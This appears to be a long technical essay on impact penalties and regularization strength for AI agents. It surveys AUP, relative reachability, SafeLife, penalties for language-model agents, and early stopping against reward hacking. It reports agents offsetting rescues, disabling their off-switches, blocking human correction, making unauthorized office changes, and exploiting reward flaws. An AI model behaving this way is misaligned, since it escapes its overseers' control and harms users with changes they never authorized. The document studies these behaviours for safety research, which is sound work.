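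A second option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But suppose the belt is carrying a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the robot incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. Its best plan is to lift the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*, and it appeared in their experiments whenever the penalty applied to lifting the vase off the belt.

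The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, taking everything the agent has already done as given. The robot is penalized once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by breaking it afterwards. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. To capture such effects, the penalty can compare simulated futures with and without the action, assuming that the agent does nothing from then on.

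Penalizing an agent for side effects relative to doing nothing works only if doing nothing is a sensible default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such defaults are hard to define without referring to a particular task.

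### Relative reachability

The penalty also needs a measure of distance from the baseline. One candidate is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. But this measure reaches its maximum as soon as a return is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more with no additional penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues instead count how many states the agent has put out of reach. Let $R(x; y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals $\gamma^n$ if the quickest route takes $n$ steps for certain, and 0 if there is no route. The *relative reachability* penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$:

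$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y}\max\big(R(s'_t; y) - R(s_t; y),\, 0\big).$$

In one test of relative reachability, a box blocks a robot's way to the goal in a small grid. Pushing the box down is quickest but wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. The robot can't exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for being unable to return is therefore the same for both, and with that penalty the robot wedged the box in the corner whichever baseline was used. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more, because every state with the box anywhere else becomes unreachable, and with this penalty the robot pushed the box right.

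The formula requires comparing every state with every other, which is feasible only in very small environments, since even a grid with a thousand states has a million pairs.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of other objectives the agent might have been given. Their method is *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). For each auxiliary objective $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could expect to earn on that objective if it took action $a$ now and pursued the objective from then on. With $N$ auxiliary objectives, and with $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the penalized reward in its simplest form is

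$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Suppose an agent can either push a crate into a corner, where it will be stuck, or walk around it. Suppose there are also four auxiliary objectives, each worth 1 when achieved but losing 1% of its value for every step taken to achieve it. For example, moving the crate to the window takes four steps, so if the agent first does nothing for one step, this objective is worth $0.99^5 = 0.951$.

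| Auxiliary objective | Do nothing | Push crate into corner | Step around crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate at the window | 0.951 | 0 | 0.941 |
| Crate at the door | 0.904 | 0 | 0.914 |
| Agent at the charger | 0.961 | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| Agent at the sink | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.923 |
| Average change | none | 0.469 | 0.009 |

The penalty for the push is about fifty times the penalty for the step, although nobody told the agent that crates matter. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.02 per move, and that the route through the crate takes four moves and the detour six. Without a penalty, the agent pushes the crate, earning 0.92 instead of 0.88. The changes over each route add up to about 0.48 for pushing and 0.06 for the detour, so with $\lambda = 1$ the totals become 0.44 and 0.82. The agent takes the detour for any $\lambda$ between about 0.1 and 15. Below that range it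 pushes the crate, and above that range it stays where it is.

Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary objectives by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1. They used 30 objectives by default, but five were enough to protect the crate. If random objectives had nothing in common, those five would have penalized wedging the crate only by luck. Turner and colleagues argue that losing options is bad for most objectives at once, including the one the designer failed to write down.

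"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests AUP and several variants in five small grids. The agent should meet five requirements, one in each grid: avoid wedging a crate in a corner, avoid bumping into a person, leave its own off-switch working, rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a pallet on a belt reach the person waiting for it.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
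|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, charging only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

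The version of relative reachability in the last row penalized only losses and used inaction from the start as its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would have passed all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the table is better evidence about baselines than about which of the two measures is better.

The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model passed the other four tests but disabled the off-switch, because it compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable it. If the only auxiliary objective is to stay switched on and $\gamma = 0.996$, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under that comparison, but would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with being shut down.

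### Relaxing the penalty as evidence grows

Turner and colleagues compare $\lambda$ to the regularization parameter in machine learning and suggest that it loosely reflects how wrong the designer thinks the stated reward might be. If so, the penalty should weaken as the agent learns what people want. Some alignment researchers have proposed this, treating the penalty as a regularizer that keeps the agent from acting drastically on little evidence. For example, a household assistant might start with laundry and dishes, and take on something like running a company only after it had learned a great deal about human values.

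The Bayesian version of Tikhonov's method suggests how fast the penalty could fall. The right strength there is proportional to the variance of the measurement errors. Averaging $n$ independent measurements divides that variance by $n$, so with a hundred measurements, the penalty can be a hundred times weaker.

However, this applies only to what the measurements cover. After a hundred weeks of doing laundry, the assistant has learned very little about when its owner would want to lay people off. So a single $\lambda$ that shrinks with the total evidence would give the assistant too much freedom in running the company. The proposal seems right to me if it relaxes the penalty separately for each kind of effect, but then the agent has to know which evidence bears on which effects.

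A temporary penalty could also be useful during testing, when developers don't yet trust an agent, even if they remove it before release.

### When the true objective arrives later

Cooks in an empty restaurant don't know what the next customer will order, so they prepare ingredients that would be useful for many dishes. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) uses this situation to derive something like an impact penalty from ordinary expected reward.

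In their model, the true objective comes from a known probability distribution over reward functions. The agent acts without knowing which one it is until a random time $t$, when a person reveals it. The agent learns nothing about the objective before then. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward in state $s$ over all the possible objectives. Let $\bar V(s)$ be the average, over the same objectives, of the most the agent could earn from $s$ onwards once it knew which was the true one. The best policy before the reveal maximizes

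$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right].$$

Before the reveal, the agent doesn't know which objective it will be given, so it can only maximize the average reward across the objectives. Afterwards, it follows the best policy for the objective it has been given, so its earlier actions affect later reward only through its position at time $t$. The first term corresponds to doing the task as currently understood, and the second to staying able to do other tasks.

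If the chance $p$ of a reveal is the same at every step, the problem becomes easier. In state $s$, the agent either learns the objective now, which is worth $\bar V(s)$, or collects $\bar R(s)$ and moves on. The value $W$ of the best policy therefore satisfies

$$W(s) = p\,\bar V(s) + (1-p)\Big(\bar R(s) + \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}[W(s')]\Big).$$

This is an ordinary decision problem in which the reward is $(1-p)\bar R + p\bar V$ and the discount factor is $(1-p)\gamma$. The ability to achieve other objectives therefore has weight $p/(1-p)$ relative to the average reward. This weight is about 0.01 if the chance of a reveal at each step is 1%, and 1 if the chance is 50%. If there will never be a reveal, the agent should maximize the average reward.

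Suppose that pushing the crate gains 0.04 on the task as currently understood, but there is a 10% chance that the true objective needs the crate and is worth 5. Ignoring discounting, pushing loses 0.5 in expected future value, so the agent should walk around the crate. If the chance were below 0.8%, it should push. The theorem provides a way to calculate whether a side effect is worth avoiding, but the calculation needs a prior over objectives, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify in practice.

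### What the theorem does not justify

AUP penalizes any change in what the agent could achieve, whether an increase or a decrease, while the objective in the theorem rewards increases. If a cleaning robot finds a master key to the building, AUP penalizes it for picking up the key, while the theorem's objective rewards it for doing so. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived AUP or any other existing method from their model, and they call the choice between the absolute value and its alternatives "more of an art than a science".

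They rewrite their objective to resemble AUP by subtracting the ability the agent would have had at the same time if it had followed some baseline policy from the start. But this quantity is the same whatever the agent does, so the baseline has no effect on which policy is best. If the possible objectives are random, the agent now has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because that keeps more options open than letting the customer eat it.

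Rewarding ability is also risky when people share the agent's surroundings. Turner and colleagues warn that the agent may prevent people from correcting it so that it can pursue its present objective. Their model rules this out by assuming that the agent's actions don't affect when the reveal happens. In reality, people have to be able to reach an agent to correct it, so the agent could delay the correction by keeping them away.

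AUP's absolute value is meant to help with this. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so disabling the off-switch greatly increases what it can achieve. A penalty on all changes discourages this, but a penalty on losses alone doesn't. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when they used inaction from the start as the baseline. Their agent disabled its off-switch when only losses were penalized, but not when all changes were. They add that penalizing gains can also discourage changes people want, as it would if the cleaning robot needed the master key to do its job.

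Turner and colleagues then tested whether AUP does well by the theorem's standard. They let each agent act for ten steps in the crate grid and the grid with the pacing person, then computed how well it could do on a revealed objective. AUP's advantage is its score minus that of an agent with no penalty.

| Revealed objective | AUP's advantage, crate | AUP's advantage, person |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random objectives, mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
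| 1,000 random objectives, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the goal, avoid the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

AUP did better on 78% of the random objectives with the crate but on only 49% with the person, and Turner and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ between the two grids. The most informative result is in the last row, where the cautious agent loses almost nothing even if the designer wants the crate in the corner, because it can still push the crate there. The agent with no penalty has already pushed the crate into the corner and can't get it out if the designer wants it elsewhere.

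These tests don't show whether the absolute value matters, because a version of AUP without it produced the same policies in both grids. As printed, though, that version penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses, which is the opposite of what the theorem supports.

### From small grids to SafeLife

Those grids have dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that relative reachability and AUP would both need further research to handle such large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, made of green cells, don't affect the reward, but they are fragile, and the agent can disrupt them just by walking past.

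*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to this game, which has billions of states, using a single auxiliary objective. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to increase this reward and 3.9 million learning the actual task with the AUP penalty, whose strength rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers measured side effects by comparing where the green cells were at the end of a game with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

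| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

For most tasks, these results average over four sets of eight randomly generated levels, with five training runs each. The researchers tested the agents on their training levels and tuned the settings only on the first task. The benefit was smaller in a separate set of runs on that task, where the penalized agent caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent and earned 98% of its reward.

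They also tried penalizing every difference from the starting state. This protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the tasks, but always lowered the reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent moved erratically and usually got no reward, since the world kept changing from its starting state whatever the agent did. AUP allowed the agent to move crates and put them back later, which the simpler penalty discouraged.

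AUP sometimes raised the reward, which is odd for a method that restricts the agent. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning, as potential shaping can. Four or eight auxiliary objectives did worse than one, although the small grids had led them to expect the opposite. When they increased $\lambda$ well beyond 0.5, the agent stopped moving entirely.

### Side effects of language-model agents

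Language-model agents now cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded every change they made. The agent made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of the runs, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had asked only for a reply to a customer. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and 8.4% otherwise. Across models, the overall rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

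The benchmark's baseline is a list of the changes that the user has authorized, and any other change the agent makes counts as a side effect. Changes that the agent didn't make don't count, which avoids the problems with clocks and conveyor belts. The benchmark measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions, but not how much harm it did.

Several researchers have tried penalties on such agents. The closest to AUP comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Nobody can compute $Q_i$ for a language model's surroundings, so they substitute scores from other models. Each overseer $q_i$ rates every available action, and the agent picks the action with the highest value of

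$$U(s,a) - \lambda \sum_i \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|,$$

where $U$ is the agent's own rating and $a_0$ is a cautious default. The method raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it when things go well, aiming for a violation rate that the user has chosen.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the profitable choice is often unethical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw it, each responsible for one concern, such as honesty or fairness. The default was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The results below are from ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

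| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the default | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed about 40% fewer violations without measurably reducing its reward, though stricter targets did reduce it. In a second test, the method also kept a coding agent's rate of deliberately planted vulnerabilities close to the chosen target, but the agent solved fewer problems. Overman and Bayati caution that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, and that the method needs a harmless default and a way to detect violations. In the games, Sonnet itself counted the violations, so any it overlooked would be missing from the table.

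Other methods penalize particular kinds of harm. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate a computer's command line, with a penalty for destructive commands such as deleting whole directories. Violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model solved about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the noise. With the penalty, it took about three times as many productive actions, so it hadn't become passive. When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept only a penalty, the model learned to do nothing in every training run.

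In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents working for one team asked another team's agents for favours that could harm a third, absent team. A penalty for causing such harm reduced the harmful share of favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of requests granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. If both figures cover the same requests, harmless favours rose from about 43% of requests to 54%, which would mean that harm fell more because agents found safer ways to help than because they helped less.

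*POLAR* (2026) is closer to reachability. It scores a proposed action by how fully the agent could reverse it. An action with an exact inverse gets the full score, one that can be compensated for at some loss gets a lower score, and one that permanently uses something up or has effects outside the system gets zero.

### A wrong penalty under strong optimization

Some alignment researchers prefer mild optimization to impact penalties. An agent with an impact penalty still searches for the highest possible score, so it can exploit flaws in the penalty just as it can exploit flaws in the original objective. If the penalty blocks one harmful plan, the agent chooses the next-best plan that the penalty doesn't block. That plan may lower the measured penalty without reducing the actual effect. A slightly wrong penalty could even make a good objective worse, as when the starting-state baseline gave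 the robot an incentive to take a customer's sushi.

If the proxy is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the penalty by at most $\delta$, the earlier bound implies that the agent loses at most $2(\varepsilon + \lambda\delta)$ compared with one that has the correct proxy and penalty. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases the loss that errors in the penalty can cause.

The complaints form is an example of a large error. An agent can take the form down and put it back up later, so if the agent's model covers the website but not the customers, a penalty based on which states the agent can still reach would be almost zero. A maximizer with this penalty would still take the form down every time, while a 10% quantilizer would still do so only 0.1% of the time.

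But a quantilizer does not actively avoid harm. If ordinary staff sometimes wedge crates into corners, it may do so up to ten times as often, whereas an agent with a good impact penalty would try not to. Critics of impact penalties accept that a mild optimizer could cause a catastrophe through negligence, but they consider this an easier problem than an optimizer that searches hard for loopholes. The two approaches can be combined by having a quantilizer rank plans by their penalized score. This would still limit how often it chose unlikely plans, however flawed the penalty was. I think this is better than relying on the penalty alone, at least where a good reference distribution is available.

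### Value-neutral, safe and useful

Another objection is that an impact penalty can't do all three things its designers want: be value-neutral, so that nobody has to specify human values first, prevent every catastrophe, and leave the agent able to do useful work.

The conflict arises because any action changes so many things. Running a computer warms the air and moves trillions of molecules. If the auxiliary objectives are random functions of the complete physical state, almost all of them concern the positions of molecules, and breaking a vase barely changes the penalty. Small actions also have large, unpredictable consequences, since delaying someone by a minute can change whom they meet and which children are born. A penalty that counted all these effects would be enormous for every action, so making it strong enough to prevent catastrophes would rule out all other actions as well.

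If designers have the agent ignore whatever people can't perceive, it will also ignore some poisonous gases. If they count only the effects that the agent can predict, as people do when they assign responsibility, the agent might prefer plans whose effects it can't predict. SafeLife avoids most of these difficulties because its world contains little besides the patterns that matter, so the network that produced the auxiliary reward had little chance of tracking irrelevant details like air molecules.

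The more promising reply is to give up strict value-neutrality. Auxiliary objectives could cover a broad sample of things people care about, such as intact furniture, working equipment and healthy bystanders, in the hope that protecting these also protects much that nobody listed. An agent could also learn from the initial state of the world, since unbroken vases in a room are evidence that people have been taking care not to break them. Sceptics answer that an agent that represents what people value might as well learn their values directly and do without the penalty. This doesn't seem to follow, because it is easier to know that someone cares about a vase than how much they would accept in exchange for it.

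The penalties now used with language-model agents already rely on someone specifying what to penalize. Li and Shi list destructive commands, Overman and Bayati's overseers look for dishonesty and unfairness, and the office benchmark specifies what each user has authorized. This approach helps only where someone has been able to specify the boundaries. For the 45 ambiguous office tasks, the benchmark treats any change as unauthorized until the agent has asked the user what they meant.

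## How strongly to regularize

The designer must choose the fraction $q$ for a quantilizer, the weight $\beta$ for a KL penalty, or the weight $\lambda$ for an impact penalty. A bad choice can cancel the benefit of regularizing. In the crate example, the agent took the detour only if $\lambda$ was between about 0.1 and 15. Inverse-problem theory has a good method for choosing the strength when we know the size of the errors in the data, and a theorem about what can go wrong when we don't.

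### Fitting the data only as closely as their errors warrant

The *noise level* $\delta$ is the largest possible distance between the observed data and the data the true answer would have produced. Errors in the data shift a regularized answer, by at most $\delta/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$ in Tikhonov's method. The penalty also moves the answer away from the truth, by an amount that grows with $\alpha$. As $\delta$ approaches zero, $\alpha$ should therefore shrink towards zero too, but more slowly than $\delta^2$, or the error caused by the data won't disappear.

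That still leaves many possible values of $\alpha$. The *discrepancy principle*, due to the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Morozov, picks one by looking at the misfit. Even the true answer can miss the observed data by $\delta$, so an answer that fits much more closely is partly fitting the errors. The principle takes the largest $\alpha$ for which

$$\|Ax_\alpha - y\| \le \tau\delta,$$

where $x_\alpha$ is the regularized answer and $\tau$ is a safety factor slightly above 1.

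For example, suppose the last number in the two nearly coinciding equations is 2.002 instead of 2.001, and let $\tau = 1.1$. The change moves the exact solution from $(1,1)$ to $(0,2)$.

| Noise level $\delta$ | Chosen $\alpha$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000005 | (0.16, 1.84) |

Both rows use the same data. With the less accurate instrument, the last digit could easily be noise, so the method ignores it. With the more accurate one, the digit can't be explained by noise alone, and the answer moves most of the way to $(0,2)$. Clason writes that "the best reconstruction is no reconstruction" when the data as a whole are no larger than $\tau\delta$, so in that case the method returns zero.

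We cannot bound the answer's error from $\delta$ alone. Clason proves that, when the inverse is discontinuous, convergence can be arbitrarily slow unless we also assume something about the true answer, such as its smoothness.

### The Bakushinskii veto

People often don't know $\delta$, so they use rules that need only the data. One of these, the L-curve criterion, picks the $\alpha$ that minimizes the size of the answer multiplied by its misfit. In 1985 Anatoly Bakushinskii showed that if the exact inverse is discontinuous, no such rule can guarantee that the answer converges to the right one in the worst case as the errors shrink to zero. This result is known as the *Bakushinskii veto*.

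Suppose a rule did have this guarantee, and give it error-free data $y$. These data are compatible with every noise level, however small, so the rule must return the exact solution for $y$. Now take a sequence of error-free data sets $y_1, y_2, \dots$ that approaches $y$. By the same argument, the rule returns the exact solution for each of them. But each is also a possible noisy version of $y$, with errors that shrink along the sequence, so the rule's answers must approach the exact solution for $y$. The exact solutions therefore change continuously with the data, which contradicts the assumption.

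In the earlier example of a measured curve's slope, a tiny, very fast ripple in the measurements could be real or noise. The measurements are identical in both cases, so we have to learn how accurate the instrument is from some other source.

The veto does not cover problems with finitely many unknowns, although Clason notes that data-only rules for these necessarily depend on the number of dimensions. It also concerns only the worst possible errors, which look exactly like the effect of some other cause. In deblurring, for example, a data-only rule can often tell the noise from the blurred picture, because camera noise is usually rough and blurred pictures are smooth. Becker (2018), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, shows that for random errors the veto holds for some classes of probability distributions and fails for others.

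Another solution is to repeat the measurement. In *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) assume $n$ measurements of the same thing, with independent errors that average zero. The spread of the measurements divided by $\sqrt{n}$ then estimates the error of their average. A hundred measurements with a spread of 0.01, for example, give an estimate of 0.001. Harrach and colleagues prove that the discrepancy principle with this estimate converges to the true solution with a probability that approaches 1, even if the error distribution is unknown. Occasionally the measurements agree too closely by chance, and the rule then regularizes far too little. These rare failures can prevent the average squared error from converging, so the method includes an optional lower limit on $\alpha$.

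### What plays the part of the noise level?

The veto suggests that a proxy's scores may not show how hard it is safe to optimize them. It doesn't prove this for AI tasks, because it concerns equations with a known forward map and infinitely many unknowns. An agent could score 10 by fixing every fault or by taking down the complaints form, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish the two. Someone has to supply separate information about how wrong the proxy could be.

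Repeated measurement helps less here than in a laboratory. Scoring an answer a thousand times with the same reward model shows how much the scores vary, but not whether they are all too high. Harrach and colleagues' method relies on errors averaging out, so it doesn't address the consistent errors that reward hacking exploits.

The most natural substitute for $\delta$ is the proxy's typical error on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues use this for their method based on chi-squared divergence. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the reference policy. Let $C$ be one plus the chi-squared divergence of some good policy from the reference, so that $C$ is large when the reference policy rarely gives good answers. Up to a constant factor, their method falls short of the good policy by at most

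$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. They are equal when $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 16$, the best $\beta$ is 0.0025 and the three terms add up to 0.12. If $\beta$ is too large or too small by a factor of three, the total is about 0.17. If it is off by a factor of ten, the total is 0.44, which is a weak guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1.

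Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may know neither $\varepsilon$ nor $C$. They also prove that, given only this information, no method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is 0.01 in this example. Better tuning therefore can't replace a more accurate reward model or a better reference policy.

The right strength may also vary between situations. *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to set a quantilizer's $q$, because the safe range could differ between possible worlds, with no value that is safe in all of them. Its example is an AI system that finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. The system should press the button if it cancels a launch and leave it alone if it starts one. A general setting for caution doesn't help much until the system knows what the button does.

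### Setting a quantilizer's fraction from measured error

Jeremy Gillen's proposal, to choose $q$ according to how far the proxy can be trusted, is a partial answer. Let $U$ be the proxy score and $V$ the intended value, and suppose that the average error over ordinary plans is at most $k$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}|V - U| \le k.$$

A quantilizer $Q$ makes no plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\pi_0$, so its average error is at most $k/q$. Therefore

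$$\mathbb{E}_Q[V] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

Lowering $q$ raises both the proxy score and the possible error. The designer picks the $q$ that maximizes the right side. If even the best guarantee is worse than doing nothing, the agent shouldn't act, much as the discrepancy principle returns zero when the data could be all noise.

In the complaints example, the rule gives the following settings.

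| Error bound $k$ | Best $q$ | What the agent does | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.01% | Always takes down the form | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 10% | Nearly always fixes the fault | 1.91 |
| 0.3 | 100% | Imitates the staff | 0.80 |

The agent fixes the fault for any $k$ between about 0.0008 and 0.1, so the designer only needs a rough estimate. The true value is 0.01, since one plan in 10,000 does 100 units of hidden harm.

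Estimating $k$ takes some care because, as with the correlation $r$, a sample of 1,000 ordinary plans will probably contain no exploit. If the designer then sets $k$ to zero, the agent takes down the form every time. A proper bound allows for what the sample might have missed. If none of the 1,000 plans is broken, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all ordinary plans are. If a broken plan does at most 100 units of harm, $k$ is at most 0.3, and with that value the agent imitates the staff. Justifying a $q$ of 10% would take about 3,000 plans with none broken. If the harm from one plan has no limit, no number of successful checks gives a finite bound on $k$.

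The checked plans must also come from the distribution that the quantilizer samples from. Suppose the company measures the error on plans by its staff but builds the quantilizer from a language model that takes down the form 1% of the time. A 10% quantilizer then takes it down 10% of the time, and its average hidden harm is 10, well above the bound of 0.1. The inequality still holds, but the company measured $k$ on the wrong distribution. Fluri and colleagues found the same problem in learned rewards.

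Error bounds calculated from theory instead of a fresh sample can be far too high. For one classifier of handwritten digits, such a bound was 16%, although the actual error rate was about 1.8%. In the complaints example, a bound nine times too large would still barely lead to a $q$ of 10%.

A more elaborate version of the proposal gives each plan a range of plausible values instead of a single score. The best policy is then not always a quantilizer, because it can leave out the top-scoring plans when their values are too uncertain. This could exclude the complaints form if the proxy's own uncertainty about such an unusual plan is high.

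### Stopping before the true reward can fall

Another way to limit optimization is to stop it early, which is also a standard way to regularize inverse problems. An iterative method starts from zero and improves the fit step by step, and one can use the discrepancy principle to decide when to stop.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a similar rule for policies. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure $\eta$, so that average reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $\eta$. The possible occupancy measures form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Training starts inside the solid, moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it hits a face, and then slides along that face and later ones. Each turn increases the angle between the path and the direction of the proxy reward, so the proxy reward rises less per unit of distance.

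The true reward points in a somewhat different direction. Suppose we know that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$. Let $J$ be the average proxy reward and $\|R\|$ the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only directions in which policies can differ. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R\|.$$

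The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance. If the next step makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy reward, this gain is $\cos(\varphi)\|R\|$. The angle between the step and the true reward could be as large as $\varphi + \theta$, and the true reward falls if that angle exceeds 90°. Such a fall is possible exactly when $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. With $\theta = 30°$, for example, training should stop once each unit of distance gains less than half the proxy reward it would gain in the best direction.

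The researchers tested the rule in small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, using pairs of rewards with a known angle between them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without early stopping, but never fell when the rule was used. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule has to protect against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, so it also stops many runs that would have kept improving. The loss was smaller when $\theta$ was small.

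Here $\theta$ plays the same role as $\delta$. Assuming too small an angle can be as bad as having no stopping rule, while assuming too large an angle is safe but loses more reward. The paper suggests estimating $\theta$ from a limited number of expert judgements, which again requires information from outside the proxy. It also derives a penalty that gives the best worst-case result among all policies, not just those along one training run. The penalty's weight is proportional to $\tan\theta$, which matches the weight derived earlier from the correlation $r$ if $r = \cos\theta$.

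### When no strength works

All of these rules assume that some setting gives a good result. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* tests this assumption for penalties on distance from a reference policy, using four small grid environments that each contain a way to cheat. In one, an agent that steps into a bucket sees every tomato as watered. In another, a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds.

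For each environment, the researchers trained three policies. The *frozen* policy, which serves as the reference, learned in a version of the environment without the cheat. The *hacking* policy learned from the flawed reward, and the *intended* policy learned from the true one. Let $J$ be a policy's average proxy reward and $D$ its distance from the frozen policy, so that its penalized score is $J - \lambda D$. Does any $\lambda > 0$ give the intended policy a higher score than both of the others?

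Beating the frozen policy requires a weak enough penalty:

$$\lambda < \frac{J_{\text{intended}} - J_{\text{frozen}}}{D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

If the hacking policy is further from the reference than the intended one, beating it requires a strong enough penalty:

$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\text{hacking}} - J_{\text{intended}}}{D_{\text{hacking}} - D_{\text{intended}}}.$$

The table gives the share of ten training runs in which some $\lambda$ met both requirements. The researchers measured distance between occupancy measures in two ways. They also made the policies random in two ways, by choosing better actions with higher probability ("soft") or by choosing the best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise ("near-greedy").

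| Policies | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | Root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | Root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Near-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the sixteen cases, no weight $\lambda$ worked in any run. We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with distance from the reference on the horizontal axis and proxy reward on the vertical axis. Changing $\lambda$ only changes the slope at which we trade one for the other. If the intended policy lies below the straight line from the frozen policy to the hacking policy, then at every slope one of those two scores higher than the intended policy.

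For example, suppose the frozen policy has distance 0 and reward 0, the hacking policy has distance 4 and reward 20, and the intended policy has distance 3 and reward 10. The intended policy beats the frozen policy only when $\lambda$ is below 3.3 and beats the hacking policy only when $\lambda$ is above 10, so no $\lambda$ selects it. As the penalty weakens, the optimum switches directly from the frozen policy to the hacking policy. If the intended policy had a reward of 16 instead, it would lie above the line joining the other two, and any $\lambda$ between 4 and 5.3 would select it. When hacking is both closer to the reference and better rewarded than the intended behaviour, no penalty of this kind can favour the intended behaviour.

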